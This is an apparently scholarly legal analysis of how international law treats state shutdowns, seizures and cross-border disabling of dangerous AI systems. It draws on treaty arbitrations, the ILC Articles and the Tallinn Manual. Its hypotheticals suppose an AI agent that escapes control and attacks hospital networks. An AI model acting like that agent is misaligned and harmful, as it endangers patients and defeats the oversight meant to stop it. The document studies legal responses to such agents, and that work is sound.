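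Sulyok's argument reveals a gap between the duty to prevent harm, which applies once a state knows, or should know, of a significant risk, and the necessity defence, which requires an established peril. Sulyok notes that the principle behind the duty extends beyond environmental law. If it covers AI, a government could have a duty to restrain a risky developer but no excuse for breaching an investment treaty to do so. The government would need a lawful means, such as even-handed safety rules adopted in advance.

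### Is the modern doctrine sound?

Some lawyers doubt that customary law contains a defence as wide as the one in Article 25. Sloane argues that the older law excused a breach only when compliance threatened the state's existence. In 1832, for example, Portugal seized treaty-protected British property to supply troops fighting an insurgency. The British government's legal adviser accepted that a treaty could give way to measures indispensable to "the very existence of the State".

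Article 25 replaced the test of a state's survival with the looser test of an essential interest, and added the comparison with other states' interests. Sloane shows how much this could matter with a 1912 case in which the Ottoman Empire had been late paying a war debt to Russia. The tribunal accepted that the empire was in serious financial trouble but rejected its defence because paying would not have endangered its existence. Sloane thinks Article 25 would probably have excused the delay. An AI agent that paralysed a country's banks for a week would raise the same issue, since the country would survive but its people would suffer badly.

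Sloane also finds the authority for the new rule circular. In 1997 the International Court of Justice called necessity part of customary law and cited only the Commission's draft. The Commission then cited the Court in 2001, and the Court treated the finished article as custom in 2004. By his account, no international tribunal had upheld a necessity plea on the merits before the twenty-first century. Several of the Commission's precedents concern officials who called a measure necessary without making any legal claim. When Canada seized a Spanish trawler in 1995, for instance, it said the seizure was necessary to stop overfishing but did not plead the defence.

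Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, argues instead that the defence is firmly grounded in custom and has a stronger history than critics recognise. He sees it as a safety valve, because international law "must sometimes bend so that it does not break". A state forced to choose between a treaty and the lives of its people would probably break the treaty anyway, and a rule with strict conditions at least gives others a standard for judging its conduct.

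Sloane's argument about the old precedents is stronger, but a government can still rely on Article 25. Both Hungary and Slovakia accepted the Commission's draft as the test in 1997, and the Court has not departed from it. Sloane does not object to innovation. He would like the defence to encourage an open assessment of the competing interests, guided by human welfare rather than the preservation of the state. That approach would suit AI emergencies, where the people at risk may live in many countries.

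Manton and Sloane also disagree about whether states would abuse the defence. In 1914 Germany invoked necessity to justify invading Belgium and Luxembourg, and its chancellor declared that necessity knows no law. Manton considers the fear of similar abuse unfounded. He is probably right about cases that reach court, because a pretext would rarely meet the defence's strict conditions. Sloane worries that international law lacks the courts and legislatures that keep the defence under control within a country. That worry is more serious for AI, since a government could justify a shutdown in a diplomatic note and never have to defend it in court.

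### When does the excuse run out?

A state's excuse for a shutdown can lapse while the shutdown continues. The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990 shows how. French agents had sunk a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand, and the two countries had agreed that two of the agents would stay on the Pacific atoll of Hao for three years. France flew one of them, Major Mafart, home early for medical treatment. It pleaded distress, a defence related to necessity that covers officials who must act to save their own lives or those of people in their care. The tribunal accepted the plea for the evacuation but found France in breach for failing to return him once the medical reasons had ended.

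The government should name the danger in its AI shutdown order and check regularly whether that danger still exists. Once engineers have removed the agent from hospital networks, it may be safe to restore the hospitals' own access, even if it is not yet safe to restore a public chatbot built on the same model. A government that waits for perfect safety before restoring anything will probably lose the necessity defence before the shutdown ends.

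Because the defence is temporary, it also limits what officials may do to the system. They can stop it and preserve the model weights, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require, so that the developer can resume service later. If they delete every copy, they cannot restore the service when the danger passes. They would have to prove that only deletion could have protected the public, which would be very difficult if a switched-off model on a guarded disk posed no threat.

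## What if the state seizes foreign-owned AI property?

A state that halts a foreign-owned data centre for a few days to stop a dangerous AI system will probably owe the owner nothing. If it keeps the building, the servers or the model weights, it will usually have to pay compensation, unless its investment treaty has a security exception that covers the taking. Tribunals have applied such exceptions in cases involving an economic collapse, a cancelled satellite contract and a building site that a drug trafficker had once owned. They disagreed most when the treaty left them to decide whether the state's action was necessary.

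### The claims an owner would bring

The owner would probably claim expropriation. A state expropriates property directly when it takes the title or seizes the property outright. It can also do so indirectly, by leaving the owner with the title but removing most of the property's value or the owner's control over it. The loss must amount to a "substantial deprivation". Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, an analysis of a Dutch intervention in a chipmaker, cites one tribunal's examples, including running a company's daily operations and interfering in its administration. A ministry that sent its own engineers to run a data centre would be doing much the same, even if it never claimed to own the building.

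Investment treaties usually allow a state to expropriate foreign-owned property for a public purpose if it does not discriminate, follows a fair procedure and pays compensation, normally the market value just before the taking. Most disputes over a seized data centre would therefore be about compensation rather than the state's right to seize it.

The owner would also claim unfair treatment, because nearly all investment treaties require "fair and equitable treatment". A state can violate this requirement without taking anything, for instance by acting arbitrarily, refusing a hearing or going back on assurances that the investor relied on. A violation takes more than an ordinary mistake under domestic law, and Wolters Kluwer cites a 2018 award that required "a blatant disregard of the applicable law" or something equally serious.

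An order like the June 2026 directive, which gave 90 minutes to comply and no supporting facts, would be vulnerable to this claim if it affected a foreign investor. Officials could reply that a real emergency left no time for a hearing, but they would need to offer one soon afterwards.

### When safety regulation needs no compensation

Governments often ban dangerous products without compensating the manufacturers. Customary international law allows this under the police powers rule. A state that regulates in good faith and without discrimination to protect the public does not expropriate anyone, even if some businesses lose a lot of money.

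In 2005 the tribunal in *Methanex v. United States* applied the rule to California's ban on a petrol additive that had contaminated groundwater. It made an exception for cases where the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate in that way. Later tribunals rejected claims over Canada's ban on the pesticide lindane and Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets. Many newer treaties, including the CPTPP and the US-Colombia trade agreement, now state the rule expressly but allow rare exceptions.

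The rule protects regulation much better than it protects acquisition. When Costa Rica took a foreign-owned stretch of coast for a national park, a tribunal held in 2000 that the environmental purpose did not reduce the compensation Costa Rica owed. Costa Rica had gained a large piece of land, whereas California got nothing it could use from its ban. This distinction is a good starting point for AI. A state is regulating if it switches off a model, but it is acquiring property if it starts using the model itself.

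The danger also has to be the real reason for the shutdown. In 2003 the tribunal in *Tecmed v. Mexico* found that Mexico had expropriated a Spanish-owned hazardous waste site by refusing to renew its permit. Local political opposition had driven the refusal more than any serious threat to health. A government that closed an AI data centre because the company had become unpopular would be open to the same finding.

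### A halt, a ban and a taking

A temporary halt is the easiest measure to defend. In the 1990s Canada closed its border to exports of PCBs, a toxic industrial waste, for more than a year, which cut an American disposal company off from its Canadian customers. The tribunal in *S.D. Myers v. Canada* found no expropriation because the closure had only delayed the company's business. It still held Canada liable for discrimination and unfair treatment, since Canada had mainly wanted to protect its own waste industry.

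Whether the state takes possession of the property matters, as well as how long the measure lasts. A state-owned Egyptian company seized a British investor's hotels in 1991 and kept them for nearly a year, and the tribunal found an expropriation. A ministry that orders a data centre's owner to switch it off for six months is therefore in a better legal position than one that occupies the building for the same period.

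A **permanent ban** on one model resembles the ban on lindane. The developer loses its local sales of that model but may still sell others, so the deprivation may not be substantial. If the ban ends the company's entire local business, the state has to rely on the police powers rule. It would then need evidence of danger and a good reason for leaving any equally capable domestic model online.

Seizing servers raises few new legal questions. Police often hold computers as evidence for a few weeks, and a tribunal would probably accept that. If the state keeps the servers permanently or gives them to someone else, it has to compensate the owner.

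**Taking model weights** is stranger because the state can copy them and leave the owner with the original. The owner then loses exclusive control of the model, which is where much of its value comes from. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can be property and that the government's disclosure of it can be a taking. An investment tribunal would probably reason similarly if a ministry passed the weights to a domestic developer. A sealed copy that officials keep only as evidence does much less harm. Deleting the local copy may also do little harm if the developer has others abroad.

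The developer would first have to show that it had a protected investment in the country. Treaties often list intellectual property and know-how, so model weights that serve local customers from a local data centre have a good chance of qualifying. A backup copy stored on a rented disk there is much less likely to qualify.

### Five rulings on Argentina's crisis

At the end of 2001 Argentina froze bank deposits, defaulted on its debt and went through five presidents in about two weeks. It then ended the peso's link to the dollar and converted dollar contracts into pesos. CMS and four other American investors brought claims under the US-Argentina investment treaty, and Argentina relied each time on Article XI, the treaty's exception for "necessary" measures. Because the crisis, treaty and defence were the same, the five cases are unusually easy to compare. CMS, LG&E, Enron and Sempra had invested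 in gas companies that lost their dollar tariffs, while Continental Casualty owned an insurer whose dollar assets lost most of their value.

All five tribunals held that Article XI was not self-judging and accepted that an economic crisis could threaten essential security. ICSID's *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024), a later award on a Colombian security exception, quotes the LG&E tribunal's statement that the severity of such a crisis "can equal that of any military invasion". The five tribunals disagreed about almost everything else.

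| Case | Treaty clause | Customary necessity | Annulment review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | Rejected, using the customary conditions | Rejected | Committee found an error but left the ruling on the defences in place |
| LG&E (2006) | Accepted for about 17 months | Accepted as further support | No decision |
| Enron (2007) | Rejected, using the customary conditions | Rejected | Committee annulled the ruling on the defences |
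| Sempra (2007) | Rejected, using the customary conditions | Rejected | Committee annulled the whole award |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | Accepted for nearly all measures | Not needed | Committee upheld the award |

The CMS tribunal thought that the crisis was severe but not a total collapse, that Argentina had other options, and that its own policies had contributed to the problem. The Enron and Sempra tribunals reached similar conclusions. The Enron tribunal explained that it had to rely on the customary conditions in Article 25 of the ILC Articles because the treaty did not define essential security interests.

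The LG&E tribunal began with the treaty, found that Argentina had needed to act immediately, and excused its measures from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. It expected the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and they had not done so.

In Continental Casualty's case, the tribunal treated the treaty clause separately from customary international law and applied the WTO's test for its own general exceptions, which includes asking whether a milder measure was available. Argentina lost only over some government bills that it restructured after the worst of the crisis, and paid US$2.8 million.

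The comparison between these cases is imperfect, because Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over all three tribunals that rejected the defence. But arbitrators' strong personal convictions don't fully explain the results either. Francisco Rezek sat on both the CMS and LG&E tribunals, and Albert Jan van den Berg on both LG&E and Enron, so each joined decisions that reached opposite conclusions on the defence.

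### Why the committees objected

The CMS committee faulted the tribunal for testing Article XI by the customary conditions but let the ruling stand. It found that the tribunal had applied the clause, though badly, and that such a legal mistake was not a ground for annulment.

The Sempra committee treated the same mistake more severely. It held in 2010 that the tribunal had exceeded its powers by applying Article 25 instead of the treaty clause, Article XI.

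The Enron committee objected mainly to how the tribunal had applied customary international law. An economist had testified that Argentina could have chosen other policies, and the tribunal treated that as proof that its measures were not the "only way". The committee said the tribunal should have decided what "only way" meant in law, including whether an alternative had to work as well as the chosen measure and whether the alternative would itself have breached the treaty. The committee also said the tribunal had not properly explained what counted as contributing to the crisis.

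The CMS ruling on the defences survived, and the Enron committee objected mainly to something else. ICSID's *Seda* award therefore oversimplifies when it groups the three cases together as awards that committees annulled partly for merging the two standards.

For an AI seizure under a clause that says only "necessary", the Continental Casualty approach is the most sensible because it gives effect to the word without importing the much stricter customary test. The Enron decision is also useful. If a computer scientist testifies that a software filter might have worked, the tribunal must still decide whether it would have worked in time and nearly as well as the seizure.

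### One satellite contract, two treaties

In 2005 the Indian company Devas leased satellite capacity from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. Devas planned to offer broadband and audio-video services over the S-band, part of the radio spectrum. In February 2011 a cabinet committee annulled the contract. The government wanted the spectrum for defence and paramilitary forces, but also for railways, public utilities and "societal needs".

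Devas's Mauritian shareholders sued India under its treaty with Mauritius, and Deutsche Telekom, an indirect shareholder, sued under India's treaty with Germany. According to IISD, India relied on its essential security interests, while Deutsche Telekom argued that India had really acted for commercial reasons and because of a corruption controversy.

The Mauritius treaty protected any action "directed to the protection of" a state's security interests and did not require the action to be necessary. In 2016 the *Devas* tribunal said that an investor who challenges a national security decision faces "a heavy burden of proof". IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018) reports that the majority nevertheless decided that India could reasonably have reserved no more than 60 per cent of the spectrum for its security. The other 40 per cent, for civilian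 uses, fell under the treaty's expropriation rule, and India was liable for it.

Germany's treaty with India covered measures only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. In 2017 the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal said it would give India some deference, because a government is closer to the facts and has more expertise. It would not reconsider the decision from scratch or require annulment to be the "only way". But because the decision also served civilian purposes, the tribunal did not accept that security needs had made it necessary to annul the whole contract. It rejected India's security defence entirely and held that India had treated Deutsche Telekom unfairly.

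A state that seizes a data centre for mixed purposes could face the same two outcomes. Suppose it takes 1,000 servers, uses 600 to trace a cyberattack and gives 400 to the tax office. It might have to pay only for the 400 under the Mauritius wording, but lose the defence for all 1,000 under the German wording. Splitting the measure seems fairer, and the German phrase "to the extent" could also have supported a split. But a tribunal can divide a measure sensibly only if the state has kept the two purposes apart, for example by recording which machines it needed for security and why.

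### When the treaty tells the tribunal what to find

*Seda v. Colombia* tested the strongest kind of self-judging clause. American investors were developing a property called Meritage near Medellín. In 2016 Colombian prosecutors began proceedings to confiscate the site, which a convicted drug trafficker had owned until 2004. They suspected that later sales had laundered money for the Oficina de Envigado, a criminal organisation.

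The investors sued in 2019, but Colombia didn't raise the security exception until its last main written pleading, more than five years later. A footnote to the exception, the same as the one in the US-Korea agreement, directs the tribunal to accept the exception once a party invokes it.

Colombia argued that the tribunal therefore could not review its decision at all. The United States, the other party to the treaty, agreed. It said that only the two governments could police bad faith, and that an investor who suspected bad faith could ask its own government for help.

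The tribunal disagreed. IISD's *Colombia successfully invokes essential security interest exception* notes that even a clause that excluded review would first need a tribunal to interpret it. Under the footnote, the tribunal still had to make a finding. Colombia also knew how to exclude review completely, since its declaration on its investment treaty with India called such decisions "non-justiciable". The tribunal was unwilling to read the same result into weaker language, given how much investors would lose.

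The tribunal therefore checked whether Colombia had invoked the exception in good faith and whether the confiscation had a plausible link to fighting organised crime. The investors objected that prosecutors had targeted their project while leaving the alleged criminals' own proceeds alone. The tribunal replied that Colombia did not have to choose the best measure, or even the one most plausibly connected to its aim, and that the site's history was enough to establish a plausible link. It dismissed the case without deciding whether the investors had bought their interest innocently, because that question was still before the Colombian courts.

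The footnote is therefore a little weaker than it looks, because a state could lose under the US-Korea agreement too if an investor proved that the state's security claim was a pretext. But that would be very hard to prove, and Colombia won even though it raised security so late.

A second tribunal was stricter about timing. ICSID's *Riverside Coffee, LLC v. Republic of Nicaragua* (2025) concerned an American-owned avocado farm that armed groups occupied in 2018, during nationwide unrest. Nicaragua's president had ordered the police to stay in their barracks. The treaty had almost the same self-judging clause but no footnote.

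The tribunal required a plausible link to security and also asked whether Nicaragua had invoked the exception early enough to give investors notice. The president's announcement in a televised interview was enough, even though he had not mentioned the treaty. The exception covered the order to the police until the end of July 2018, when the unrest subsided, but not the government's later handling of the occupation. Latinvex's *BakerHostetler Secures Nicaragua Victory* (2025) reported that the tribunal nonetheless dismissed all the claims against Nicaragua.

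EJIL: Talk!'s *Essential Security Interests Exceptions and the Limits of Self-Judgment* argues that the ruling tightens review of self-judging clauses. That seems right, since Colombia's late plea might well have failed before this tribunal. A government that seizes a data centre should publicly state its security reason that day and not assume the exception will still protect it once the attack is over.

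### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes inexpensive chips for European carmakers, among others. On 30 September 2025, after reports that parts of the business would move to China, the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law on wartime shortages. The minister could then block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, but the state took no shares and production could continue.

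In October an Amsterdam court imposed emergency measures on Nexperia at the request of its non-Chinese executives, and the Chinese management lost control. China responded to the minister's order by restricting exports of the company's chips. The minister suspended the order on 19 November but did not revoke it, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026).

Wolters Kluwer doubts that the order was an expropriation, because the minister had not yet used it to block anything. A claim of unfair treatment is more plausible, since the government had stretched a law meant for war or similarly extraordinary circumstances. But the law was already in force when Wingtech invested, and applying it poorly may not be enough for the claim to succeed. The court's measures hurt Wingtech more than the order did, but investors rarely win claims over court decisions unless the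 proceedings were gravely unfair.

If Wingtech proved a breach, the Netherlands could not invoke a security exception, because its treaty with China does not contain one. It would have to plead necessity under customary law, and that plea would probably fail. The ministry had said that it wanted to prevent chips from becoming unavailable in an emergency, which suggests that the emergency had not yet arrived. China's export restrictions later showed how damaging a shortage could be, but they were a response to the Dutch order. They also showed that China could interrupt supplies even while the order was in force, so it is doubtful that the order was the only way to protect them.

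Wingtech notified the Dutch government of a treaty dispute in October 2025, which started a six-month negotiation period. In May 2026 it still intended to start arbitration and was seeking about $8 billion, according to IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026). Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reported that legal experts considered full compensation unlikely. No tribunal has ruled on the claim.

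The dispute has also reached national courts. Wingtech has sued in China under a law against foreign sanctions. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech in Amsterdam, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million, and Wingtech said it would appeal (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

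A government could easily treat an AI developer the same way, leaving the foreign owner its shares but taking a veto over where the model weights go. The Dutch experience suggests that such a veto might not be an expropriation until officials use it. It also shows that the owner's home state can retaliate long before any tribunal hears the case.

### When the state still has to pay

If a treaty's security exception covers a seizure, the state normally owes nothing under that treaty. The investors in *Seda* argued that the exception only stopped a tribunal from ordering Colombia to return the property, and that Colombia still had to pay for it. The tribunal answered that compensation is owed only for a breach, and that the exception meant there was no breach. It added that tribunals usually award money for an expropriation anyway, so the exception would have made no difference if the investors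 were right. The *Riverside* tribunal agreed. It declined to follow *Eco Oro*, where Colombia remained liable despite an environmental exception, because that exception was a different kind of clause.

A clause that begins "Nothing in this Agreement" seems to override the duty to pay for expropriated property, since that duty is part of the agreement. This can be harsh on an owner who did nothing wrong, such as a landlord whose tenant rented a few servers to an attacker. The owner might still have a claim under the host state's constitution. The owner's home government could also bring a claim under the customary rules on foreign property, if a court had jurisdiction.

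Even a successful exception may cover only part of what the state did. The *Devas* tribunal wrote that a state cannot invoke security and "simply erase the effect of previous wrongful actions". Argentina still had to compensate LG&E for losses outside the 17 months of crisis. If officials harass a data centre's owner for a year and then seize the building during a real attack, the exception may cover the seizure but not the harassment.

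Whether a state owes compensation is less settled when it relies on customary necessity, because Article 27 of the ILC Articles leaves the question open. The CMS tribunal thought Argentina would have had to pay even if its necessity plea had succeeded, whereas the LG&E tribunal left investors to bear their losses from the crisis period.

For seized AI property, the CMS tribunal's view is more persuasive. An attack on hospitals may force a government to take over a data centre within an hour, but it rarely prevents the government from paying the owner a year later. Since refusing to pay is not the only way to protect the hospitals, necessity could excuse the rushed procedure but not the failure to compensate the owner. The owner may still receive less if it contributed to its own loss, for instance by ignoring warnings about the AI agent on its servers.

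### The seized data centre under two treaties

Suppose an AI agent is attacking hospital networks from a foreign-owned data centre, and the operator refuses to disconnect it. Ministry officials shut the facility down and take control of it. Engineers remove the agent within ten days, but the ministry keeps the building for eight months, copies the model weights for its own cyber agency, and then gives the servers to a domestic cloud company. Two treaties apply. One protects measures the state "considers necessary" for its essential security, without limiting them to listed circumstances, while the other protects only measures that are "necessary".

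| What the state did | Self-judging treaty | Non-self-judging treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day shutdown | No payment | Probably no payment |
| Eight months in the building | Payment due for most of the period | Payment due for nearly all of it |
| Copy of the weights for the cyber agency | Possibly no payment | Probably payment |
| Servers given to a domestic company | Payment due | Payment due |

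The state may not need an exception for the shutdown, because the police powers rule probably covers it. If it does need one, the link between the shutdown and protecting hospitals is obvious under the self-judging treaty. Under the other treaty, the tribunal would decide whether the shutdown was necessary, with some deference to the officials. The operator's refusal would help the state a great deal, because it removed the mildest alternative.

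The original reason for the seizure no longer applies after ten days. The ministry could say it was searching the machines for hidden copies of the agent, which is believable for a few weeks but not eight months. Under the non-self-judging treaty, the owner could also argue that engineers should have copied the disks and returned the building.

The treaties differ most in how they would treat the copied weights. The ministry could plausibly say that its cyber agency has to study the model to defend hospitals against the next attack. A tribunal applying the *Seda* test would not ask whether a licence or a supervised inspection would have served equally well, so the state might get a very valuable model without paying. A tribunal that had to decide what was necessary would ask about the licence, and would probably make the state pay at least the price of one.

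Giving the servers to a domestic company would not protect any hospital, so the security exception should fail under either treaty. The owner could claim the servers' market value just before the taking. The state could not reduce that value much by citing the agent, because the servers would work just as well for another customer.

If the treaty has no security exception, as is the case with the treaty between China and the Netherlands, the state would rely on the police powers rule to defend the ten-day shutdown and plead necessity as a fallback. It would almost certainly have to compensate the owner for everything it did after those ten days.

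## Could a state lawfully disable an AI system in another country?

A state may disable an AI system in another country if that country consents, or if a treaty or the UN Security Council has authorised the operation. Without such permission, necessity might excuse a limited remote operation against a system that is already doing grave harm, but almost certainly not an air strike on a data centre.

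The security exceptions in trade and investment treaties would not justify disabling an AI system in another country. Each exception covers only obligations under its own treaty, but the other state would complain about an intrusion on its territory, which breaches customary law and perhaps the UN Charter.

### Which rules would the operation break?

The most serious legal obstacle is the **ban on force**. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, a case study from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, explains that the ban also covers operations whose scale and effects are comparable to those of armed force. Blowing up a data centre or burning it down through a remote operation is plainly a use of force, but stopping one program on its servers almost certainly is not.

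The rule of **non-intervention** forbids states from coercing each other over matters that each state may decide for itself, such as its political system or economic policy. Removing a runaway AI agent does not coerce the other state if its government also wants the agent gone. Disabling a government's own AI system until that government changes its policy would probably breach the rule.

**Sovereignty** is the rule a remote operation is most likely to break. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) reports that only the United Kingdom has questioned whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. Other states disagree about how much harm a breach requires. Physical damage, injury and permanent loss of function are the clearest cases, while a short interruption is borderline. A state that pauses a foreign AI system for an hour and leaves it intact can therefore argue that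 it broke no rule. A state that makes the servers unusable will need a defence.

### Can necessity ever excuse force?

Under Article 26 of the ILC Articles, no customary defence can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. Lawyers agree that the ban on aggression, the gravest form of unlawful force, is such a norm, but they disagree about whether the ban on lesser uses of force is also peremptory. If it is not, necessity might in principle excuse a small forcible operation, such as destroying a few servers.

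Arimatsu and Schmitt take the narrow view that the peremptory norm covers only aggression. They argue that peremptory norms allow no exceptions, but a state may lawfully use force in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation or with the other state's consent. Kajtár (2021), in *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations*, reports that other supporters of this view rely on a 1980 International Law Commission report, which was ambiguous about lesser uses of force.

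Kajtár disagrees with them. The same report described the duty to refrain from "any forcible violation" of another state's territory as peremptory beyond doubt. When the Commission later called the ban on aggression peremptory, it cited a passage of the Nicaragua judgment about the general ban on force. The argument about exceptions is not decisive either, because the peremptory norm may be the ban together with its exceptions.

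Kajtár also argues, without relying on peremptory norms, that the Charter implicitly excludes necessity as a defence for using force. The Charter was written for emergencies and permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so a further exception for necessity would defeat that scheme. State practice supports this reading. By Kajtár's count, only Belgium has pleaded necessity for using force since 1945, over its interventions in Congo in 1960 and Kosovo in 1999. The United States relied on self-defence after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

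The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential restatement of the law on cyber operations, records that its experts could not agree on whether necessity can justify force. Some would allow it in rare cases, because a state might otherwise have no lawful response to an attack that is too small for self-defence and that nobody can trace to a government. The gap is real, but using necessity to fill it would let a state use force against a country that had done nothing wrong, so Kajtár's view is the safer one for a government to plan on.

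The dispute hardly matters for a missile strike on a data centre, because such a strike could well be aggression, which necessity cannot excuse on either view. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists the bombardment of another state's territory. The *Torrey Canyon* precedent does not support such a strike, because Britain bombed a wreck that lay outside any state's territory.

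### Necessity for operations without force

Under Rule 26 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a state may act out of necessity against a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest when this is the only way to protect that interest. Schaller (2017) points out in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* that the rule sounds less strict than Article 25 of the ILC Articles. Rule 26 is worded as a permission, while Article 25 bars states from invoking necessity unless they meet certain conditions. Rule 26 also omits the conditions that the state must not seriously impair other states' essential interests and must not have contributed to the danger. The experts' commentary restores both, so a government that read only the rule would overestimate its freedom to act.

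CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* quotes eight states that accept the defence in cyberspace. Japan and Switzerland do so in general terms, and the Czech Republic adds that the damage need not be physical. The other five go into more detail or stress the limits:

| State | What it accepts | Limits it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | Power, water and banking are essential interests, and losing almost the whole internet could be grave enough | The damage must be imminent and objectively verifiable, and mere inconvenience is not enough |
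| France (2019) | Necessity can apply to a cyberattack too small to be an armed attack | The response must stay peaceful and not seriously harm the other state's vital interests |
| Germany (2021) | A state may launch counter-operations before it knows where an attack came from | It should keep trying to find out who is responsible, and should not be quick to call an interest essential |
| Norway (2021) | A state may disrupt an attack that runs through a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty | The breach must be temporary and the obligation less weighty or urgent than the interest at risk |
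| Sweden (2022) | Necessity applies in cyberspace | It will "only rarely" be available |

These statements fit an escaped AI agent fairly well, because the state does not have to show that anyone is to blame. Schaller notes that even a natural disaster can create a state of necessity, so an agent that attacks without human direction can too. But the group of eight states is small and includes neither the United States nor China. In 2017, Schaller knew of no state that had invoked necessity in response to a cyber incident.

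Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, describes a hypothetical case in which malware is hours from bursting a Norwegian gas pipeline. Investigators trace the malware to a server near Moscow but cannot tell who owns it. Norway could plead necessity to justify disabling the server without proving that Russia was responsible for the attack.

Lahmann would expect Norway to try defensive steps at home first, such as disconnecting the affected part of its network. Norway should also normally notify Russia, unless that would be futile or make things worse. If Norway had followed a prepared emergency plan that escalated from mild to intrusive steps, Lahmann would give it the benefit of the doubt even if experts later found that a milder step would have worked.

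An AI agent attacking hospitals from rented servers abroad would raise the same issues, and officials might not know whether disabling one group of servers would stop it. Arimatsu and Schmitt would ask whether a reasonable state would have acted the same way in the circumstances, and they do not require certainty of success. They would allow only the operation that does the least harm to other states when several have about the same chance of working.

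A majority of the Tallinn experts thought that a state cannot claim necessity if another state is able and willing to remove the danger lawfully. A minority considered only what the threatened state could do by itself. The majority's view fits better with the Commission's reading of "only way", which counts cooperation as an alternative. But an offer of help should count only if the help would arrive in time.

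The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* and Lahmann differ on whether a state's poor security at home counts as contributing to the danger. The manual says that a state can still invoke necessity if it merely failed to protect its own networks. Lahmann thinks complete negligence should rule out necessity if it helped cause the emergency, though he would expect less of states with fewer resources. His view is more convincing, because a government that ignored years of warnings about its hospital networks should not be able to pass the consequences on to another country.

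### The risk of abuse

The defence of necessity is unusually easy to misuse across borders because it can justify harming a state that did nothing wrong, and often no court can hear the dispute. Lahmann recounts that the United Kingdom warned, while the ILC Articles were still in draft, that the defence would be open to "very serious abuse across the whole range of international relations". In an earlier article, *“Hacking Back” by States and the Uneasy Place*, he called the customary doctrine a problem for the rule of law in cyber emergencies.

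Schaller worries about escalation because cyber incidents develop quickly and their sources are hard to identify. A state may mistake spying for the first stage of an attack and disable foreign systems in response. The other state may then see this as an attack.

Schaller particularly criticises the Tallinn experts' test of imminence, under which a peril is imminent once the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. The test makes sense if a state can prove that a specific attack is coming. Without such proof, a government could claim that almost any training run by a rival left it one last chance to act. Schaller also doubts that the test reflects customary law on necessity.

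### Would self-defence or countermeasures work better?

Self-defence can justify force only in response to an armed attack. O’Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, explains that a cyber operation counts as an armed attack only if its scale and effects match those of the gravest uses of conventional force. An AI-assisted attack that caused many deaths could reach that level, but stealing data or briefly disrupting a bank's website would not. Force must also be the last resort, so a state may not bomb a server if a software patch would stop the attack.

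The victim must also identify the attacker. This is even harder if an AI agent escaped by accident, because there may be no attacker in the usual sense. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack by a private group using an AI agent can trigger the right of self-defence. Some states and scholars would let the victim strike the group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. O'Meara finds too little state practice to treat this as established law, and France has expressly rejected it for cyber operations.

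Countermeasures have a lower threshold but require the other state to have broken the law first, which it might have done without attacking anyone. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Suppose officials in one country learn that an AI agent in a local data centre is attacking foreign hospitals, and could stop it but refuse. The victim state might then lawfully disable the agent as a countermeasure.

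Arimatsu and Schmitt report that Germany accepts that this duty applies to cyber operations and Israel does not. Even where the duty applies, a government that tries to stop the agent and fails has not breached it. A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury, cannot be used to prevent a future wrong, and does not excuse harm to third countries. If the agent runs on servers in three countries and only one government is protecting it, countermeasures can justify the operation only in that country.

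| Defence | What must have happened | Can it justify force? | Does it work if the other state did nothing wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack has occurred or, on a disputed view, is imminent | Yes | Disputed |
| Countermeasures | The other state has broken an obligation | No | No |
| Necessity | There is a grave and imminent peril | Probably not | Yes |

A government that cannot trace an agent to any state may therefore be able to justify disabling it only on grounds of necessity. If it can prove that the other country's government knew about the agent and refused to act, it should rely on countermeasures first, because it would not have to show that disabling the agent was the only way to protect itself.

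### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance in AI. A state that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

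Two American lawyers, Corn and Jensen (2023), asked in *“Attacking” Big Data* whether the United States could lawfully interfere with the data that China uses to develop AI. Their summary in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024) concludes that developing AI is extremely unlikely to count as an actual or imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. Nor does it usually amount to unlawful intervention, which would permit countermeasures.

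They still think that some sabotage could be lawful without any legal defence. A carefully limited operation that corrupted data might fall below the threshold of force, and it would breach the rule of non-intervention only if it was coercive. They say coercion depends on the intended outcome, for instance whether the United States meant to dictate China's actions. They do not recommend such operations.

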